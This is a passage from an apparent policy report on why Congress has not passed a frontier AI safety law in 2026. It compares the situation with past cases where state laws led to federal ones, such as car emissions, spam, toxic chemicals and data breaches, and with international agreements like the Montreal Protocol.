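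Opponents also fear losing future state laws. Bullock expects states to pass tougher rules from 2027 to 2029 as the dangers become harder to deny, and the June draft would have blocked those rules. Its ban was due to end after three years, but Congress so rarely passes AI laws that a modest framework from 2026 could remain the only one long after it became inadequate.

The scope of the June ban was uncertain too. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed California laws on training data and on watermarks for AI-generated content among those the ban would displace, wholly or in part. Based on how courts have read similar clauses, Bullock thinks it would also have reached Texas's AI act and possibly many laws on children's chatbots. In one case, the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on pork sales because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal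 government could do. A chatbot law that a company can obey only by retraining its model might be struck down for the same reason.

Bullock suggests that most safety advocates would support or at least accept a one-for-one exchange, in which federal rules on audits, frameworks and incident reports replaced only state rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. It preserves state laws that protect minors or govern how people use AI, and it lets state attorneys general help enforce the federal duties. The group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to the website Capitol Releases. It also signed the September letter asking for a federal floor, which suggests it would still prefer to keep the states involved.

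The clause became narrower but lost its three-year limit. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Unless the clause on state law were also delayed, Congress could block state requirements before the federal ones took effect. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

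Trump's Commerce Department would run the federal system until January 2029, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns. Democrats would therefore be giving up laws that officials in California, New York and Illinois want to enforce, in return for stronger federal laws that the department might neglect to enforce.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

In September the Senate came closer to a deal than the public debate suggested. Thune, the majority leader, and Cruz were working with Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about biological, nuclear and other catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the bill would impose a duty of care and let the government block the release of some models, subject to challenge in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to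 Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) says senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions.

California's governor vetoed a bill with similar powers in 2024. Two senior Republicans were now willing to discuss such powers in return for overriding state laws. Their willingness is probably the best evidence that preemption can win Republican support for strict duties, though the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would hold and never published a text.

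The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing before she would consider overriding state law. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that she had made her concerns public. Republicans could not ignore her because they held 53 seats and needed seven Democrats to end a filibuster.

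Congress also ran out of time to act before the election. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety. By September 16, with the House about to leave for six weeks, the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election because there was no bipartisan agreement yet (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

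Trump's attacks on the idea of AI risk made a deal less attractive to Republicans, but they can't have started the disagreement. He called the danger a hoax on September 14, three days after the report of renewed disagreement. Senators probably failed to settle the testing question while they had time, and Trump's posts then removed much of the pressure on Republicans to keep trying.

### Trump's changing statements

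In posts on September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

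Trump had changed his tone about the risk more than his view of what to do about it. He denied there was a problem in September, but by November he admitted there was one and wanted the executive branch to handle it. That leaves some room for a modest law, especially one that overrides state rules, which his December 2025 order asked Congress to pass. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. A Democratic bill that kept every state law and added binding federal duties would give Trump almost nothing he has asked for.

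### Where members of Congress stand

Republicans in Congress are less united than Trump's posts suggest. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that AI companies could "self-regulate" and that a moratorium on development would give China the lead. Tillis rejected the word "hoax", but wanted industry to design the rules before Congress wrote some of them into law. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not think any solution was close to a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that they had barely discussed the subject at their party's policy lunch that week.

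Democrats agree that AI needs rules but disagree about what to concede to get them. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI, though some House Democrats disliked her preemption clause. Ted Lieu of California has a separate bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Trahan calls the FRONTIER Act a start. She wants the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety in public, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its voluntary testing program, according to The Information.

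Members of Congress are also forming caucuses. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the Innovators Caucus, which Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, set up for small AI businesses. It also plans to work on a federal framework. Another new House caucus is devoted to AI safety. A caucus can introduce members to one another and to the subject, but it cannot bring up a bill.

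The balance inside the Democratic Party will matter more from January, when Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, so the next Senate bill may start from the objections that helped stall the last one. The bill would still need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. The most obvious concession to offer those Republicans is some preemption, which is the one Cantwell has been most reluctant to make.

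### Congress compared with the states

California, New York and Illinois passed their laws while Congress was stuck. Four differences help to explain why.

| | The three states | Congress in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | A majority in each chamber | A majority in the House, 60 senators to end debate |
| Party control | Democrats held the governorship and both chambers | Republicans held the presidency and both chambers |
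| Agenda time | Many hundreds of bills pass each year | A few hundred laws in two years |
| What companies could win by lobbying | Softer duties, or a copy of another state's law | Softer duties, and the removal of state laws |

The filibuster explains inaction only in the Senate, though it gets most of the blame. The House, like state legislatures, needs only a simple majority to pass a bill, and the FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors there. But House leaders thought companies could police themselves and never made the bill a priority. Party control seems to have mattered more than the filibuster, and it will be split from January.

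Limited agenda time is one reason Congress has not passed an AI safety law. California's governor signed about 800 bills in 2025, while the 2023–2024 Congress enacted fewer than 300 laws in two years. A state senator backed by a determined committee chair can get a bill through in a few months. In Congress, an AI bill competes for time with budgets, nominations and wars, and leaders seldom bring it to the floor until its sponsors have settled their differences.

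Lobbying also works differently in Washington because Congress can override state laws, which no state can do to another. A company facing SB 53 could only try to weaken it. In Congress, a company that might accept the FRONTIER Act's duties has a reason to hold out for broader preemption, and opponents of preemption have an equally good reason to stop any bill that might include it. The industry was less guarded in 2023, when OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Congress held hearings that year but passed no AI safety law.

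Congress can pass a law on AI when these obstacles are absent. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Its main Senate sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar, who later failed to agree on catastrophic risk. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

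Teenage victims could describe what had happened to them, Melania Trump campaigned for the Take It Down Act, and major technology companies supported it. The bill added a federal crime to the many that states already had and required no state to give anything up. Even so, it took two attempts to pass, because the House let an earlier version die at the end of 2024. Cruz and Klobuchar could evidently work together, so Congress's later failure to pass an AI safety law had more to do with preemption, testing and the president than with a general inability to cooperate.

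Solender notes that the parties in Congress most often work together after a crisis, and gives the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022 as examples. The president wanted to sign each of those laws. The AI incidents of summer 2026 led to letters, caucuses and new bills, but the president did not want to sign those bills.

### A committee for AI

The competing bills would put different agencies in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, Trahan and Obernolte the Commerce Department, and Lieu and Moran the Department of Homeland Security. Each choice involves different congressional committees, whose chairs tend to protect their jurisdiction. Lieu has privately urged Democratic leaders, who are about to take control of the House, to create a bipartisan select committee on AI.

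A select committee is a temporary body that a chamber sets up for one subject. The House can create one by simple majority, without the Senate or the president. In January 2023 it voted 365 to 65 to create one on competition with China. Such a committee can hold hearings and work out a shared position, but it usually can't send bills to the floor, so Lieu's committee would still depend on the permanent ones to do that.

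A joint committee would include both chambers, and Congress set a precedent for one in the early nuclear age. Three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, a special Senate committee led by Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut, was working on atomic energy. Its members had to learn the physics from scientists, and they argued for months about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, less than a year after the bombing. The act created a civilian commission and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of each nine could be from the same party. Every atomic energy bill went through the committee, and the commission had to keep it fully informed.

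The joint committee model is attractive for AI, which is just as technical and is split among just as many committees. But in 1946 Congress was regulating something the government already owned. There was no industry to lobby against the bill and no state law to preempt, and Truman wanted to sign it. The joint committee later grew so close to the nuclear program it oversaw that Congress abolished it in 1977. A similar body for AI could give members of both parties a place to negotiate, but they would still have to decide what happens to the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

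## When state laws led to national ones, and when they did not

Congress has responded to state laws in different ways. It let California keep stricter limits on car exhaust, overrode most of its law on junk email, and has never passed a general law on data breaches, though all 50 states have. State laws seem to make a federal law more likely when they become expensive or awkward for companies that both parties listen to. But the federal law may be weaker than the state laws it replaces, and support from both parties in a state may not carry over to Congress.

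### How a state law can lead to a federal one

When a state acts first, Congress can see what a rule costs and whether it works. In 1967 George Murphy, a Republican senator from California, argued that letting his state keep its own exhaust standards would help the whole country, because California could test different pollution controls. This argument works best when a law has measurable results, as exhaust standards do. A law meant to prevent a rare disaster may look equally successful whether or not it has any effect.

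Companies that want one rule instead of many can do more than evidence to bring about a national law. When states adopt inconsistent or increasingly strict rules, an industry that would rather have no regulation asks Congress for a single standard that overrides them. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, call this defensive preemption. The idea builds on a 1985 article by the legal scholars E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, who argued that the first significant federal air pollution laws came partly from carmakers and soft-coal companies seeking protection from state rules.

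Suppose, with invented numbers, that obeying one state's AI law costs a developer $10 million a year, and that each additional state with a different law adds another $10 million. A stricter federal law that replaced them all would cost $25 million. The developer would prefer the state laws if there were two, at $20 million, but the federal law if there were three, at $30 million. If all three states passed the same law, its costs would stay near $10 million and it would have little reason to ask Congress for a federal one. The developer would most prefer a federal law that overrode the state laws and imposed no duties, so it will probably ask for that first.

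Politicians may also compete for credit. Once an issue is popular, a president and a rival in Congress can try to outdo each other with tougher proposals, and neither wants the blame for weakening the result. Elliott and his coauthors used this competition to explain why the Clean Air Act of 1970 was so much stricter than industry wanted.

Supporters of regulation have their own reasons to go to Congress. A state that regulates alone may fear that factories will move to a laxer state, and it can't stop pollution that drifts in from its neighbors. DeShazo and Freeman add that state climate laws left environmentalists unsatisfied. Because industry and environmentalists were both asking for federal action, the two scholars expected that climate legislation would soon include a national cap on emissions with tradable permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on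 it. Even when both sides want a federal law, they can disagree so much about what it should contain that none passes.

David Vogel, a political scientist who has written a history of California's environmental policy, offers an explanation based on market size. Companies that must meet a strict standard to sell in California often find it cheaper to meet it everywhere, which gives them less reason to fight a similar national rule. Vogel named this the California effect in the 1990s. In an interview published as *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment* (Fox, 2018), he said he was most surprised by how often California businesses had been on both sides of environmental fights.

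### California's limits on car exhaust

California passed a law in 1959 that led to the country's first emission standards for cars, according to *State Authority to Regulate Mobile Source Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Dotson, 2019). Los Angeles had severe smog, an unusually large share of it came from cars, and the city's business leaders wanted something done. Vogel says carmakers did not object much at first, because only one state had standards and they weren't very onerous.

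In 1965 Congress authorized national standards for car emissions without overriding state ones. When New York began considering its own standards, alarmed carmakers told Congress that they needed a single national standard. The National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources* records that federal health officials and both chambers of Congress agreed.

The Air Quality Act of 1967 gave the carmakers most of what they had asked for by barring states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. But it required the federal government to waive the ban, under certain conditions, for any state that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had. One was that the state needed stricter standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", and Los Angeles smog plainly qualified.

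The fight over California's exception divided members of Congress by region more than by party. Republicans and Democrats from California defended it, and so did the state's Republican governor, Ronald Reagan. John Dingell, a Democrat whose Michigan district included Ford, led the opposition. Robert Kennedy, a Democratic senator from New York, advised California's senators to win over Southern Democrats by making it a question of states' rights. The bill passed both chambers with no votes against it.

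Three years later the Clean Air Act set much tougher national limits and kept California's exception. The Senate vote was unanimous and the House vote was 374 to 1, according to Indie Auto's *Was the Environmental Protection Agency run by ‘zealots’ in the early-70s?* (2024). The House bill was weaker than the final law. Democrats controlled Congress and Richard Nixon, a Republican, was president, the same division of power that will begin in January 2027.

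Nixon had a strong electoral reason to sign. Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016) describes how he tried to look greener than Edmund Muskie, the Democratic senator who led on air pollution and was a likely opponent in 1972. In his State of the Union address, Nixon boasted that his pollution program would be the most expensive in the country's history. Manheim's *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (2020) gives more weight to the oil well blowout off Santa Barbara in January 1969, and to a distrust of federal regulators shared by the legislators in both parties who wrote the act.

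In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's car emissions standards, provided they copied them exactly. This left carmakers with two sets of standards to meet, when they had wanted one and feared 51. Federal officials approved California's requests for waivers almost routinely, at least 71 times between 1968 and 2017 by Dotson's count.

The agreement between the parties did not last. In 2019 Trump's first administration revoked California's authority over greenhouse gases from cars, although four large carmakers had already made a deal with the state. Joe Biden's administration restored it. In June 2025 Republicans used the Congressional Review Act to reject California's waiver for its zero-emission car mandate. The act lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a recent federal rule, and only one Senate Democrat voted with the Republicans. *Crippled by the CRA* calls this a novel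 and controversial use of the act, and California has sued to overturn the rejection. A state power that depends on a federal agency's permission is therefore less secure than one written into a federal statute.

### Health insurance in Massachusetts

In April 2006 Mitt Romney, the Republican governor of Massachusetts, signed a law that required nearly every adult in the state to have health insurance. The law subsidized people who couldn't afford it and set up a marketplace where they could compare plans. It had passed the state House 154 to 2 and the state Senate 37 to 0. Romney vetoed a charge on employers that offered no insurance, but the legislature overrode him. Both parties had reason to hurry because the federal government had threatened to withhold hundreds of millions of dollars in Medicaid money unless the state changed how it covered the poor.

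Within a few years of the law's passage, the share of residents without insurance fell by about half, a result that other states and Congress could examine. When Democrats in Congress wrote the Affordable Care Act, they used much the same structure and consulted some of the same experts.

The Senate passed the Affordable Care Act in December 2009 by 60 to 39, and the House passed it in March 2010 by 219 to 212, with 34 Democrats opposed. No Republican voted for it in either chamber. In his 2012 presidential campaign, Mitt Romney defended the law he had signed in Massachusetts but promised to repeal the federal one.

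Health insurers did not follow the pattern that DeShazo and Freeman describe. States had always regulated them, and they were not mainly trying to avoid differing state laws. They offered to accept customers regardless of medical history if the law made everyone buy insurance, and they fought a proposal for a government-run competitor. States that met the federal minimums kept most of their power over insurance. In 2012 the Supreme Court also let each state decide whether to expand Medicaid. Massachusetts still requires residents to have insurance, although Congress ended the federal penalty for being uninsured as of 2019.

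The Massachusetts example is a reason to read less into the Illinois House's 110 to 0 vote for an AI safety law. Republican legislators in Massachusetts were a small minority dealing with a local problem, and their votes were a poor guide to how senators from other states would respond to a Democratic president's main domestic bill.

### California's spam law

By 2003 more than half of all email was spam. Ford (2005), in *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act*, counts 36 states with laws against it. Most of these laws banned particular kinds of deception or required senders to identify themselves. In September 2003 California passed a much stricter law that banned companies from sending commercial email to people who had not agreed to receive it. The law let individuals sue and was to take effect on January 1, 2004.

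An email address doesn't show which state its owner lives in. A company that sent advertising across the country would have had to treat every address as possibly Californian, so California's law would in effect have applied nationwide. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004), this led the email marketing industry to lobby Congress for a less restrictive law that overrode state laws. Congress had considered but not passed dozens of spam bills in the preceding years. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, less than three months after California's governor signed the state's law.

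The CAN-SPAM Act let companies send unsolicited advertising until the recipient told them to stop. Companies had to use honest subject lines and give a physical address, but individuals could no longer sue. Datamation's *Lawmakers Spam Bill Is a Turkey* reports that the House voted 392 to 5 for the bill, with four Democrats and one Republican against. No senator opposed it. Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat, voted no because she felt "an obligation to defend the legislative work of my state". Two decades later, she opposed California's SB 1047.

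States could still punish false or deceptive email, and Ford argues that they kept more enforcement power than the industry believed. But the strictest state rule never took effect. State attorneys general had opposed the federal bill, complaining that it had loopholes.

The federal law did very little about spam at first. Seven months later, one security company found that only 1% of spam complied with it. California's law might have done no better, because senders hid their identities and often worked through other people's computers overseas. The CAN-SPAM Act is good evidence that Congress can replace a strict state law with a weaker federal one by an almost unanimous vote, but we can't infer much from it about how well California's law would have worked.

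### State rules on toxic chemicals

The main federal law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) so little usable authority that the agency failed to ban most uses of asbestos. States began restricting chemicals on their own. According to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, these state laws added momentum to efforts to reform the federal law because they raised fears of a fragmented system and drew attention to how little the EPA had done.

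Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat from New Jersey, and David Vitter, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced the first bipartisan reform bill in May 2013. Halper (2013) reported in *California and Other States Fight Changes to Toxic Chemicals Law* that the chemical industry was willing to accept a stronger EPA but insisted on limits to state power in return. A lawyer for California's attorney general warned senators of "potentially crippling effects" on the state's consumer protection laws.

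Lautenberg died less than two weeks after introducing the bill. Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, took his place in the talks, while Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, tried to block the bill until its sponsors improved it. The negotiations lasted three more years. In May 2016 the House passed the compromise by 403 to 12, with nine Democrats and three Republicans opposed, according to Keller and Heckman's *House Passes TSCA Reform H.R. 2576* (2016). The Senate approved it by voice vote on June 7. Republicans controlled both chambers, and Barack Obama, a Democrat, signed the bill.

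The Lautenberg Act takes state powers away one chemical at a time. State restrictions on a chemical from before April 22, 2016 still stand. For other chemicals, a state can act until the EPA begins a formal review. The state then has up to 18 months to pass a rule before a pause on new state rules begins. The pause can last up to three and a half years while the EPA studies the chemical, and states can ask for a waiver during it. Once the EPA finds the chemical safe or restricts it, the federal decision largely replaces later state rules.

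Boxer told the Senate that she would have preferred a federal floor but couldn't get one. Her consolation, recorded in the Congressional Record's *TSCA Modernization Act of 2015* (2016), was that "if a bad EPA takes no action, States will be free to act." Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat who had supported an earlier version, objected that 18 months was too short for a legislature and that the pause set a bad precedent.

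Watnick (2019) notes that industry groups widely praised the act, while consumer groups were less enthusiastic. During the debate, Vitter had thanked five people at the American Chemistry Council by name, along with their leader. By 2024, however, the council wanted what its chief executive called "surgical tweaks" to the law (Borst 2024). Samora (2026) reports that trade groups' support had disappeared by April 2026, after manufacturers faced delays in getting new chemicals approved. An industry may help pass a bipartisan law and then stop supporting it when an agency starts to enforce it.

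### Data breaches

In 2002 a hacker got into a California government database containing payroll records for about 265,000 state employees. That year the legislature passed a law, effective in 2003, requiring companies and agencies to tell Californians when someone had stolen their personal data. In 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal information, admitted that criminals had bought its records on about 145,000 people. It first told only the Californians among them, because no other state required it to tell anyone. People in other states asked why their own legislatures had not given them the same right, and many states passed similar laws over the next two years.

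In March 2018, South Dakota and Alabama became the last two states to pass data breach notification laws. Both had Republican governors and legislatures. California's idea took 15 years to reach every state, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2018).

Congress never passed a general data breach law. It wrote separate rules for some industries, such as health care, and in 2009 the House approved a national bill without a recorded vote, but the Senate did not take it up. Companies kept asking for a national law. McDonald Hopkins' *50 out of 50* (2018) describes "constant pressure for one uniform national law", and Haynes Boone's *New Alabama and South Carolina Data Breach Laws* (2018) mentions another House draft that would have overridden state laws. In 2015, 47 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress not to override them. Banks and retailers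 also disagreed about who should bear the duties, and several congressional committees claimed jurisdiction.

The state laws differed in their deadlines and definitions, and some went further, such as Alabama's, which also required companies to keep data reasonably secure. But a company could manage these differences by notifying everyone under the strictest rules that applied. Companies disliked the patchwork but could tolerate it, which probably made it easier for them to reject national bills that would have cost them more than the state laws did. Once most people were covered, consumer advocates had little to gain from a national law and could lose stronger state protections.

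### How AI compares with the five cases

The table puts frontier AI beside the earlier cases. Its entry for party control refers to the Congress that convenes in January 2027.

| Issue | Control of Congress and presidency | Federal vote | What industry wanted | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust, 1967 and 1970 | Democratic Congress, with a Democratic president in 1967 and a Republican in 1970 | Almost no opposition in either party | One national standard | California's power to go further, which other states could copy from 1977 |
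| Health insurance, 2010 | Democrats held both | No Republicans in favor | More customers and no government-run competitor | Most insurance regulation |
| Spam, 2003 | Republicans held both | Four House Democrats and one House Republican opposed | A weaker national rule in place of California's | Laws against deception |
| Toxic chemicals, 2016 | Republican Congress, Democratic president | Nine House Democrats and three House Republicans opposed | A federal system with limits on states | Older rules, and the power to act where the EPA had not |
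| Data breaches | Has varied since 2002 | No general law passed | One national rule in place of state laws | Nearly all their powers |
| Frontier AI | Democratic Congress, Republican president | No general law passed | Mostly light national rules in place of state laws, though Anthropic backs stronger safeguards | Undecided |

Congress passed federal laws on car exhaust in 1970 and chemicals in 2016 under divided government, but both times the president wanted to sign a law. Trump wants federal law to override state AI rules but may not accept strict requirements in return.

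AI meets several of the conditions that helped state laws lead to national ones in the past. Three states with large markets have passed laws, and the industry has supporters in both parties. One state's rules can also affect the whole country, because a developer would find it hard to train a separate model for each state. In this respect AI is more like spam than cars, since a carmaker could build one car for California and another for everywhere else. If a large state adopted a duty of care like the one in SB 1047, developers might have to follow it nationally, and they would probably demand preemption much more urgently.

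*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston 2014) explains federal environmental laws by regional advantage. Johnston argues that industrialized states with dirty air wanted national minimum standards partly to make it harder for cleaner, less developed states to compete for factories. Climate legislation failed, in his account, because most states relied on coal or gas and would have been worse off in the short run. By this theory, a frontier AI law might face less regional opposition, because its direct cost would fall on a few companies, mainly in California, and most members of Congress have no frontier developer at home to protect. Developers could still warn legislators elsewhere that strict rules would reduce investment in data centers.

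The largest missing condition for a federal law is state laws that conflict in ways companies find costly. California, New York and Illinois have copied one another, so their laws are too similar for that, and there is less pressure on Congress to act. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January, and a similar deadline pushed Congress to act quickly on spam, but at first these laws will add little to what California already requires.

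AI safety regulation also lacks the proof of success that Massachusetts could offer. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. A year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the law works. The reports could be better evidence if they reveal dangerous incidents that companies would otherwise have kept quiet.

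The competition for credit is also weaker than in 1970. Nixon expected to face Muskie at the next election, while Trump can't run again and has much less reason to outdo Democrats on safety. Republicans who want their party's nomination in 2028 may feel differently, but they can't sign bills before then. The public also cared more intensely about pollution then than it does about AI now. Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, cites a poll in which the share of people naming pollution or ecology among the nation's most important problems rose from 1% in May 1969 to 25% two years later. A slightly smaller share picked AI as a priority in Navigator Research's October poll, even though people could pick five.

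Companies today might also escape state laws through the lawsuits that Trump's 2025 order called for. If those lawsuits succeeded, developers would shed state duties without accepting federal ones, so they would have little reason to bargain. A deal in Congress would become more attractive to them if the lawsuits failed.

Of the five cases, the debate over chemicals regulation around 2013 is probably the closest to the one over AI now. Some Republicans and parts of the industry were willing to accept federal authority in return for limits on states, California objected, and the negotiators could not agree on terms. The chemicals law passed three years after the first bipartisan bill. At the same pace, an AI law would follow the House draft of June 2026 in mid-2029, after Trump has left office. A single case is a weak basis for a forecast, but it suggests that a negotiation that stalls in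 2026 could still lead to a law.

### Why famous cases mislead

Four of the five cases ended in a federal law, but they are not a representative sample of state laws. People remember the California waiver and the early state bans on aerosol sprays with ozone-depleting chemicals because something important followed. Thousands of other state laws led to no federal law, and few people write their histories. A fairer test would list every new kind of rule that at least three states adopted within, say, two years of one another, and count how many Congress later enacted in some form. The share would surely be far below the 80% in these five cases.

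A state law that came first also may not have caused the federal one, since both could have resulted from the same change in public opinion. According to Distillations, about a third of Americans in 1965 thought air and water pollution were serious problems where they lived, and roughly 70% did in 1970. Johnston argues that states were already regulating air pollution wherever it was a problem. If so, the Clean Air Act could have passed because voters everywhere had become richer and wanted cleaner air, and California's standards may mainly have shaped the act's rules on cars.

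The same doubt applies to health insurance. Democrats had tried to expand coverage nationally for decades before Massachusetts acted, and they would probably have tried again in 2009 anyway. The Massachusetts law had more influence on what they proposed than on whether they tried. During the 2008 primary, Obama opposed requiring adults to buy insurance, but as president he accepted a bill with that requirement, which the Massachusetts law also included.

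The evidence that a state law caused federal action is stronger for spam than for chemicals. Congress acted on spam within weeks of California's law, and marketers openly named that law as their reason for lobbying. Chemical manufacturers also faced new rules in Europe and Asia, and the federal chemicals act had been failing for decades. Even for spam, the state law seems to have affected the timing of the federal bill more than its contents. Datamation reports that by January 2003, months before California acted, nearly everyone involved had agreed on a rule letting people opt out.

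State laws may even make a federal law less likely. Once all 50 states required notice of data breaches, a national rule would mostly have been a convenience for companies. If the three AI laws satisfy voters and developers, Congress may see no need to act.

### Which case each side would choose

Supporters of preemption can point to the Air Quality Act of 1967, when both parties accepted that a national industry needed national standards. But Congress had authorized federal standards two years before it overrode the states, and it let California set stricter ones. A similar AI law would let one state keep stricter rules and let others copy them exactly. That exception would be harder to justify legally, because California got its waiver partly for its smog, while a dangerous AI model would threaten people in Ohio as much as people in California.

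The CAN-SPAM Act is a warning to those who want to keep state laws. Congress used a popular cause to replace a strict state rule with a lenient federal one, and hardly anyone voted no. The comparison fits the 2025 moratorium better than it fits the latest bills. The FRONTIER Act's duties are not lenient, so the greater danger there is weak federal enforcement, though a few well-known AI companies should be easier to police than anonymous spammers.

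Negotiators would do better to study the Lautenberg Act, particularly its rule that most state powers lapse only after a federal agency has acted. Under a similar rule for AI, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would stay in force until the Commerce Department had a working system. If the secretary neglected the job, the states would remain in charge. The pause in the chemicals law would work badly for AI, though. Three and a half years is a tolerable time to study a solvent that companies have sold for decades, but AI developers replace their best models within months. The EPA also had staff and long experience with chemicals, while the government's AI testing body is small and new.

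The Affordable Care Act shows that a party can turn a state's policy into a lasting national law without help from its opponents, and some Democrats may prefer that example. But Democrats held the presidency and 60 Senate seats then, and they will have neither in January.

The history of breach notification supports the view that states can regulate AI safety themselves, because it shows that a modest duty to disclose can spread to states of both parties without help from Congress. AI laws may not need to spread nearly as far to be effective. A breach law protects only the residents of the state that passed it, whereas three states' AI laws already cover any large developer that does business in those states. But people kept receiving letters about stolen data, which gave legislators in Alabama and South Dakota a reason to act. By contrast, reports of AI incidents go to state officials, and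 the public sees only a yearly summary.

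## Whether AI safety can be an international project

California, New York, Illinois and Congress cannot regulate a Chinese developer that does no business in the United States. The United States could place duties on such a developer only through an agreement with the Chinese government. The president and senators who will decide whether there is a national law will also decide what the United States can offer in return.

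### What the United States can promise

A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. From January, that would take at least 11 Republican votes if every senator attended, the same number needed to override a veto. Only the president can negotiate a treaty and complete its ratification, so the United States can't ratify one before 2029 unless Donald Trump wants it. Congress would probably also have to pass an ordinary bill to impose an AI treaty's duties on companies, and opponents could filibuster that bill.

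Presidents usually avoid the two-thirds vote by making executive agreements, which account for the great majority of American international agreements since the Second World War. Congress approves some of them by ordinary law, as it does with trade deals. Others rest on the president's own powers and can commit the government only to what the president may already do. Suppose Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents within 72 hours. Trump could order federal agencies to pass on what they knew, but he would need statutory authority to make developers report incidents to those agencies.

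The next president can also withdraw from an international agreement. In March 2015, while Barack Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear program, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. A government that expects a withdrawal will offer less in return for an American promise, or ask to receive its benefits up front.

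Senate approval helps agreements last, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties too. George W. Bush left a missile defense treaty with Russia in 2002, and Trump left one on medium-range missiles in 2019. In a 2019 study of several thousand agreements, the legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. That may be partly because presidents send the Senate the agreements that already have broad support.

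A divided country can sometimes negotiate international agreements well. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 1988 that negotiators can win concessions by pointing out that their legislature would reject anything weaker. But this works only if the other side believes the legislature would accept some version of the deal.

### How ozone became a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Oregon passed the first state law against CFC sprays in 1975, and federal agencies banned most of them in 1978. Pumps, roll-ons and other propellants were cheap, and many customers had already switched to them.

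The ban gave American companies a reason to want rules abroad, because their European competitors could still sell CFC sprays. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and further American limits began to look likely. The next year, the main American industry group supported international limits. DuPont, the largest producer, had been working on CFC substitutes for uses other than sprays and could expect to sell them.

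The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s and gave poorer countries ten extra years. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join brought little commercial advantage. Some of President Ronald Reagan's officials opposed strict limits, but Reagan sided with the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency. The Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0 in March 1988. Democrats controlled Congress and the president was a Republican who generally disliked regulation, much as will be the case in January.

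### Why climate agreements did not last

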